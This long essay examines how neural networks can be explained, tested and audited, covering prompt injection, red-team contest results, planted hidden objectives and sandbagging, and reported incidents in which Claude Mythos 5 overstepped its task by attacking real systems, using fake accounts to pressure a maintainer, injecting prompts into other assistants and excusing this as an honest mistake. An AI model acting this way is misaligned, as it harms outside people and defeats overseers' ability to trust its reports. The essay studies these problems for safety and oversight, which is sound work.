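An accident shows why explaining a self-driving car's behavior by its beliefs and aims may not be enough. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One could say that the car did not expect her to cross its path, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found a more useful explanation. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Engineers can repair that fault in every car. Investigators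 were able to find it because it lay in how people had designed the software, whereas a fault in the weights of a network would have been much harder to find.

Zerilli's point holds for most people who receive an explanation. The network's weights would be as little use to the refused applicant as a scan of a loan officer's brain. But an explanation that gives reasons can also be false, like Haiku's claim that it carried the one. Treating people and machines equally does not require accepting either's explanation without checking it.

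### Reasons that justify and reasons that caused

Much of the disagreement arises because "reason" has two meanings. A *justifying* reason counts in favour of a decision, whereas a *causal* reason is what led to it. The low income cited in the bank's false letter might justify a refusal, but it did not cause this one.

Courts mostly ask officials to justify their decisions and show little interest in the mental processes behind them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court objected that lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision. Juries in American criminal trials usually give no reasons. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' argument, since the law trusts people with serious decisions without knowing how their minds produced them.

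But courts don't accept every good reason. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply a better one later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Emails and other documents showed that the Secretary of Commerce had wanted the question long before he gave this reason and had gone looking for an agency to request it. The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

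The real reason for a decision therefore matters in law when a false one could hide something improper, and investigators look for it with whatever evidence they can get. The EU's duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data extends the same idea to automated decisions. For a network, test runs can provide the kind of evidence that emails provide about a person's decision.

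People can easily invent reasons to justify a decision. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Participants rated formal education as more important when the man had it than when the woman did, so their decisions appeared to follow from the job's requirements. When participants had to set the criteria before seeing the candidates, they no longer preferred the man. A bank could take the same precaution with a neural network by deciding in advance which factors may count, then checking that no others changed the outcome.

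Sheh and Monteath observe that people often have to accept a plausible explanation because the true one is unavailable, as with the many decisions people make unconsciously. There is less reason to accept a merely plausible explanation of a machine's decision when a few test runs could show that it is false.

### Questioning a person and rerunning a network

Those who accept weaker explanations from people than from networks sometimes point out that people share a background. When a loan officer explains that an applicant seemed unreliable, a colleague can roughly predict what the officer would say about the next one, because they have similar experiences and values. A network may use the same words but behave quite differently than a person would, as the chatbots trained on insecure code did.

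Nisbett and Wilson's findings about outsiders cast some doubt on this argument. The outsiders could predict the reasons participants would give, but those reasons were often false. A shared background may help us predict people while also making their false explanations more convincing. Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations sound just as natural. But a model can produce such an explanation even when its own process is nothing like a person's, so a model's plausible explanation is even weaker evidence of how it made its choice.

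People can also be questioned about their choices. A lawyer can confront a loan officer with her files, question her colleagues and point out that she approved a similar applicant the week before. Petitmengin's interviews suggest that skilful questions can help people recall something true about a choice. A chatbot can easily be questioned a thousand times, but its answers after a choice may only elaborate on what is already in the conversation. A lending network that outputs only a score cannot answer questions.

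A loan officer can also lose her job or be sued if she lies about her reasons, which gives her a motive to be careful. Nobody can punish a network in that sense, but the people responsible for it can be held to account. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the woman who was supposed to supervise the car, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the law holds a company responsible, the company needs to know enough about its system to prevent harm, and a court needs enough evidence to decide whether it did. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue on such grounds that developers should not gain capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Accountability can therefore justify asking for more evidence about a network, even when its explanations are no worse than a person's.

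In other respects a network is easier to examine than a person. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names common among white Americans got about 50% more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. The result showed discrimination across many employers, but not why a particular employer had rejected a particular CV. With a network, a researcher can submit the same CV under each kind of name, using an exact copy that retains nothing from the first attempt, and compare the scores. She can repeat this for every applicant. She can also change the activity inside the network, as Lindsey did, far more precisely than anyone can change the activity in a loan officer's brain.

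Only people with access to the network benefit from these advantages. An applicant who cannot run the bank's network, or get a regulator to do it for her, is no better off than if a person had refused her. She may be worse off, because she cannot ask the network to explain the refusal, as she could with a person.

### One mistake in every branch

A biased loan officer can harm the applicants she sees, but a network with the same bias may decide applications at every branch of a bank, and at other banks that buy it. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who tries all three has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, of being wrongly refused by all of them. If the banks use the same network and the same data, the chance is one in ten. Each bank is as accurate as before, but a hundred times as many good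 applicants are refused by all three. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often.

People's mistakes are also correlated. American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods for decades before anyone used a neural network, because their staff followed the same policies and shared the same prejudices. The gap between people and networks is therefore smaller than a factor of one hundred, but a shared network removes even the differences between individual loan officers.

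Scale is the best argument for demanding more of networks than of people. Finding the true reason a loan officer refused an applicant helps that person and perhaps a few others, but a network may refuse a hundred thousand people for the same reason, so a bank can justify spending far more to find it. Scale does not justify demanding a complete account of the network for each refusal. If the bank knows that the network refuses applicants from postcodes above a certain default rate whatever they earn, it can correct the fault everywhere without knowing what every weight does.

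## Prompt injection and the limits of standard security testing

Security testers have long-established methods for finding faults in ordinary software, and most of these methods depend on knowing how the software works inside. Language models have a common weakness called *prompt injection*, in which somebody slips instructions into text that the model was only supposed to read. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, warned that developers may never be able to fix this weakness in the way they fixed the most similar one in ordinary software.

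### Commands and data

A website may ask for a customer's name and insert it into a database command, such as one that looks up her account. If the program simply joins the two pieces of text, a visitor can type something that the database runs as a further command, and perhaps see everybody's account. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands. A *parameterised query* prevents it by sending the command with a blank in it and the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

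Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applicants' documents for a loan officer. The model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as one long text. An applicant could hide a sentence in her rent record instructing the model to recommend the loan, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker doesn't prompt the model directly.

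In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so its developers can enforce the separation. A language model uses all its text, instructions and data alike, to predict what comes next. Developers can mark the applicant's documents as data, train the model to prioritise the bank's instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but they rely on a tendency the model has learned rather than a rule that software enforces. An engineer can identify the mechanism that keeps a customer's name from being run as a database command, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that keeps a rent record from being treated as an instruction, let alone show that it always works.

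David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026.

### What each step of testing relies on

Even a simple program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. A tester can still trust it after a few dozen sums, because she can see that the same few instructions handle every pair. One test can stand for many others only because she knows this structure. Boiten argues that large networks lack such structure, and he lists what testers lose as a result.

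Testing starts from a *specification*, which states what each part of a program must and must not do. The bank can specify what its assistant as a whole should do (summarise the documents and ignore any instructions in them), but it cannot specify the parts, because they came from training rather than from a designer. Even the specification of the whole is vague, because a good summary should still mention some instructions, such as a landlord's request that the bank telephone before it decides.

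In a *code review*, a colleague reads the program and looks for known mistakes, such as a database command pasted together from a visitor's text. She can review the code that runs a language model, but this code may be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one. The difference is in the models' weights, and she can't review billions of weights by reading them.

*Unit tests* check one part of a program at a time, assuming that the part will do the same job wherever the program uses it. According to Boiten, a large network has no parts that can be tested this way. Even the route Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute the last digit of a sum is not yet understood well enough. If it were, a tester could check it fully with the hundred possible pairs of last digits.

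*Coverage* measures how much of the program the tests have run. If a tenth of the lines have never run, the testers know where to look next. Boiten objects that every computation in a neural network uses the entire system, so testers learn nothing from coverage.

In a *penetration test*, people attack the finished system as a criminal would. This step carries over best to neural networks, where it is usually called *red teaming*, because it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. But testers learn less from each successful attack on a neural network. When they break into a website, they can often trace the break-in to a line of code and search the rest of the program for the same mistake. With a successful prompt injection, they instead find a piece of text, which an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

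A programmer then writes a *patch*, which changes the faulty lines. A network's developers can block the offending text, but attackers can rephrase it. The developers can also train the network further, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere. Such changes spread far in the chatbots that learned to write insecure code, although a little more training undid most of the damage. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left *agents* (models that act by operating other software) easier to hijack.

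Finally, a *regression test* repeats the old tests to check that the patch has not broken anything. Developers can rerun old tests on a new version of a network, so Boiten's view that regression testing is impossible for networks is too strong. But with ordinary software, developers can also see which parts the patch left unchanged. After retraining a network, they cannot assume that anything stayed the same, so passing an old test tells them little about how the network handles other inputs.

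Testers can therefore test the whole system, though Boiten calls such testing "a drop in the ocean". They have little reason to think that the result of one test indicates the results of many others.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Statistics can give the size of the drop. Suppose the assistant fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The probability that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is given by

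(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure probability p is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower that limit to one expected failure, the tester would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic helps with another of Boiten's objections. Many networks choose their output partly at random, so one correct answer shows only that the network can answer that question correctly. If the tester asks the same question 300 times and gets no wrong answer, she knows the rate of wrong answers is below about 1%. She can therefore deal with the randomness, but only by repeating every input many times.

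All of these figures are valid only if the tests are a random sample of the system's actual use, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one in a million documents from honest applicants would make the bank's assistant recommend a bad loan. A random sample of 10,000 of these documents has only a 1% chance of containing one. But an attacker who finds one such document can send it repeatedly, and the assistant will fail every time.

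*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar difficulty for a bank that buys its lending model from an outside company. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on sample cases, but these checks miss what the model does on rare inputs. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some flaws that no feasible amount of testing will detect.

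The theorem does not cover every way of planting a flaw. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can tamper only with the labels of training examples. In that case, a defender who has the model's weights can reconstruct what triggers the flaw, using no more labelled examples than the attacker needed to plant it. The weights do not supply those examples, though, and the defender may struggle to find any.

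### Attempts to rebuild coverage

If testers could measure how much of a network they had tested, they would at least know where to look next. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed such a measure. They first confirmed that ordinary code coverage is useless here. In most of the systems they tried, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. So they counted units instead:

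neuron coverage = units that at least one test activates above a threshold ÷ all units

The program DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and uses the gradients of their outputs to alter an input step by step, looking for changes that make the networks disagree and also activate idle units. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to supply the right answer. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. On a laptop, it produced an input that exposed an error within a second on average. One network for self-driving cars correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the photograph was slightly darker.

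These errors were real, but they alone do not show that high coverage makes a good test, because the search optimised for both disagreement and coverage. Tests with full coverage can still miss a problem, as the small lending network shows. The refused applicant activates unit B and not A, while the successful applicant, with an income of 0.8, a debt of 0.1 and a postcode rate of 0.5, activates A and not B. Testing these two applicants therefore gives 100% neuron coverage, and both decisions may look sensible, but neither test reveals that a high enough postcode rate outweighs any income.

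Larger networks can reach full coverage almost as easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all units. Coverage also depends on the threshold, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same activity in a six-unit network counts as 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

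Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising coverage improves a set of tests. They took two standard methods of altering images to fool a network and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the units of a layer. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They compared coverage with three qualities of a good set of tests and got 64 results for each quality.

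| Quality of the tests | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are varied | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These are correlations, and being fooled by an altered image is only one kind of defect. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the aim of testing, though they do not call it useless. They add that code coverage may not predict how many defects a set of tests finds in ordinary software either. Lacking an equivalent for neural networks may therefore matter less than Boiten's objection suggests, although code coverage does identify lines that the tests have not run.

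Newer measures have other problems. A leading one from 2023, called NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the units' activity varies. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit activities of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. If the testers add two more tests with activities of 5 and −5, it drops to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to about 10% in experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still think it useful for generating new tests. Boiten's objection to coverage has held up fairly well, since even with these newer measures testers have no dependable way to tell when they have tested enough.

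### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C recommends that developers stop looking for a complete fix for prompt injection and assume that attackers will sometimes succeed. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with more powers than the person who tricks it into using them. He therefore advises developers to restrict the model's powers with ordinary software. He says a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule he takes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

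Under this rule, the bank's assistant cannot open other customers' files, send messages or approve loans while it reads an applicant's documents. An ordinary program enforces these limits, and every step of standard security testing works on that program. The bank can therefore be confident, without explaining the network's weights, that a deceived assistant won't send anyone's data to a stranger. Banks already treat their staff in much the same way. They require a second signature for large transfers because a clerk may fall for a forged letter.

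The assistant can still write a misleading summary, because its job requires it to write summaries. Many attacks misuse abilities that a model needs. In one test scenario, an attacker tries to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read so that the user misses the deadline. No permission setting can prevent this if the user wants the assistant to sort her mail.

The bank could add a second model that looks for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, warns that such detectors are also vulnerable and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. It also describes designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. Its advice concerns attackers who type to the model directly, but it applies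 equally to an applicant who submits a doctored rent record.

David C accepts that some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for those. This is close to Boiten's position, which allows networks where the rest of the system catches their errors, but it is often unclear whether any part of a real system does this. A loan officer who reads only the assistant's summary of the documents will not notice that a hidden sentence in them shaped it. She probably will if she also reads the documents, but then the assistant has saved her little work.

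### What red teams find

Because nobody can rule out successful attacks, developers now try to measure how often attacks succeed. The largest published results on indirect prompt injection come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

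Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the model also concealed the harmful action, so these rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Users of such a system cannot rely on the model's account of what it did, just as they could not rely on Haiku's account of how it added numbers.

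An attack success rate of 0.5% gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. The chance varied between scenarios, however. Opus 4.5 resisted every attempt in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results and failed at least once in the other 13. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario if people spread them evenly. By the rule p = 3/n, even a scenario with no successful attacks could still fail in almost 1% of similar attempts.

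For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. When testers search a program with a fixed number of bugs, new finds should become rarer as fewer bugs remain, but successes here did not become rarer. This may be partly because people reused attacks that worked. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and found one template that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz likewise warns that a larger set of attacks may hide many repeats of the same attack. The number of successes is therefore a poor guide to how many different weaknesses a model has.

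Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, a strong model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the attacks on strong models exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions. This is a guess based only on inputs and outputs, and they did not look inside the networks to check it. They conclude that better training alone will not be enough and that developers also need to separate untrusted text from whatever controls an agent's actions.

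The contest made attacks easier than usual because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but each attack had only one turn to succeed. The models are also a year old, and models can improve quickly. When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Results like these go out of date as models and attacks change. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation covers one moment and may miss attacks that someone with more time, money or luck would find, so they recommend continuing to test after release. Gray Swan has repeated its contest five times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest that pays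 people for successful attacks on agents as customers use them, with their surrounding software, so it tests the permissions and filters along with the model.

### What the European standard requires

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI turned much of this practice into a formal standard, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Developers must have every model they release tested as part of a security assessment. Developers and the organisations that use a system must give it only the permissions it needs on other systems. Those organisations must also test the system before putting it into service and log what it does.

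ETSI recommends independent testers but does not require them. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it afresh, which is a sensible response to Boiten's complaint about regression tests. It concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite these controls.

Under the standard, developers *should* make it easy for people to assess a system's outputs, for example by making them explainable, but they can meet every strict requirement on testing and permissions without explaining any output. This is reasonable for security that ordinary software can enforce. But it leaves a gap, because neither restricting permissions nor passing every test can rule out a model misusing a power it needs.

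ETSI also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help address threats. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether such monitoring could catch attacks that are not visible in a model's final answer. If so, the bank could notice that a hidden sentence had influenced the assistant even when the summary looked normal.

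## An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Security testers could better judge where to look for misuse if they knew something about a model's aims. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a language model an aim that it would not reveal and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

### Planting the aim

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues took Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chatbot that added 36 and 59, and trained it further on made-up documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of these flaws and to deny that it aimed to do so.

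The model now put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited the other five flaws, although it knew of them only from the documents and the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting them. A list of 47 bad habits would therefore not have fully explained its behavior. The teams had to find the aim behind the habits, which was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

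### Three teams out of four

The teams had three days to find something worrying about the model, without knowing what it was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, including the features a sparse autoencoder found in it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers. All three teams with full access found the hidden objective, but the fourth did not.

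The successful teams could uncover the hidden objective in several ways. They could search the training data for documents about language models and find the invented flaws. They could look at which features were active while the model gave an odd answer, and find that the same features responded to text about reward models. They could also use the model's ability to write both sides of a conversation. The researchers had trained it not to reveal its aim when writing as the assistant, but had not extended this training to the user's side. When someone gave the model the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, it sometimes wrote openly about the flaws.

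Every team that could examine the model's internal features could also search the training data, so no one can tell how much of the success came from the features. The two methods also overlap, since researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it. Writing the user's side of the conversation requires neither the weights nor the training data, but it does require control over the raw text the model receives, which ordinary customers don't have.

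### Fifty-six more models

Comparing the methods required more than one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each one, they made four versions of the model by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour (sample conversations or 40,000 documents describing it) with two ways of training the model to conceal it (one weaker, one stronger).

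The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
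| Auditor writes the opening of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. As a group, the internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and concealed their behaviour by the weaker method, but they made almost no difference on models trained on sample conversations.

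Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right clue without helping the auditor. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes could not tell the clue from noise, and sometimes saw the clue but drew no conclusion. A more capable auditor might do better with the same internal evidence, so the table is a poor guide to what an expert could achieve with the tools.

These results make the success of Marks's teams look less general. Their model had been trained on documents describing its flaws, and models trained this way were the easiest to audit. When the agent had such models continue raw text, it found the behaviour more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger concealment training. A model that developed an aim by accident might never have been trained on a description of it.

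### How much a clean audit proves

Every model in AuditBench had something to hide, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one. That matters a great deal for security. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, that an audit finds 58% of these aims, and that it wrongly accuses 10% of the other models. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden aim is

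0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

The clean audit has only halved the original 10% probability. If the audit raises an alarm instead, the probability rises to about 39%, which would justify a closer look at the training data but would not prove that anything is wrong.

Automated auditors have also played the original auditing game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that their agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. If one such agent audits a model and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

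Human auditors have also failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Tests of the models' outputs failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones well. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but were also unreliable. A little training on correct answers, sometimes on a single example, restored the hidden abilities, but it could also improve models that had not been trained to underperform. As with the chatbots trained on insecure code, developers could remove the problem more easily than explain it.

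### An attack that nobody had planted

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a security challenge in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict the model's hacking were off.

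In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried again to get the code accepted. The maintainer never accepted it, and AISI found no actual harm.

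The record of the model's actions shows all this, but not why the model attacked. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. Clearer information should have stopped the attack if this was a sincere mistake, but if it was an excuse, the model might only have come up with a better one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the challenge, and let the model continue in a simulated copy of the situation. Once they had added about four pieces of evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. But with 16 pieces, it still attacked every time. When they also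 added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that it was in a simulation were often bad. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Clearly invalid arguments like this one always favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they could not easily verify.

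### What the internal evidence added

Internal evidence is one possible check on a model's account of itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5 in a security challenge. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

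In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The September assessment withdrew this explanation, saying the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Much of the evidence for the change came from rerunning the model. Investigators showed individual pieces of the output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but was about as likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement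 that the target was on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Anthropic then used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The first was the natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's activity into text. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the translation indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the translation described a real one. The second tool measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

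Both results are consistent with the model having unspoken doubts, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The translation tool can produce false statements, and even an accurate translation can be ambiguous. For example, "a real payment page" might only mean that the page had loaded properly. The tool also described some of the model's answers to investigators as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may refer to the text rather than to a hidden motive.

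The evidence was slightly stronger for another model in the assessment because there was a comparison group. This unreleased research model had broken into other companies' systems. In 210 answers, it said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway. The translations of ten of these answers consistently suggested rationalisation. Investigators found no reliable sign of it in the comparison answers, where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

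So the internal evidence added some support to a conclusion that investigators had mostly reached by other means. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. This is a little uncomfortable, because the written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the PyPI incident, it judged from the model's arguments that no real harm was taking place. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

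Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning, and its pre-release audits had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The most practical remedy, cutting the test environments off from the internet, did not require understanding the cause. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

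It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. In 100 simulated challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic thinks better training may be responsible. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so AISI cannot rule out that they were careful only for that reason. Internal evidence could be more useful here than in the PyPI case, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

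### What outside evaluators can examine

Outsiders depend on developers for the access they need to look for such evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Access to the model's weights and internal activity, which they call *white-box* access, lets auditors mount stronger attacks and study the model more closely. Access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which they call *outside-the-box* access, lets auditors examine how the developer made the model and decide what to test.

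Marks's three successful teams had both kinds of access to some extent. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full written reasoning but lacked information about their training. They suspect that the training too strongly favoured completing tasks, but could not check this without that information. Anthropic had the information and did not find a definite cause either.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer may have used earlier versions internally for a long time, and some of the worst incidents could happen during that period.

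In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A separate agreement lets METR investigate the four incidents from September, read transcripts from before and after them, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident.

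METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require some redactions. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did at least publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. In disputes like CK's over her credit score, by contrast, a public authority or a court, rather than the company, decides what stays secret.

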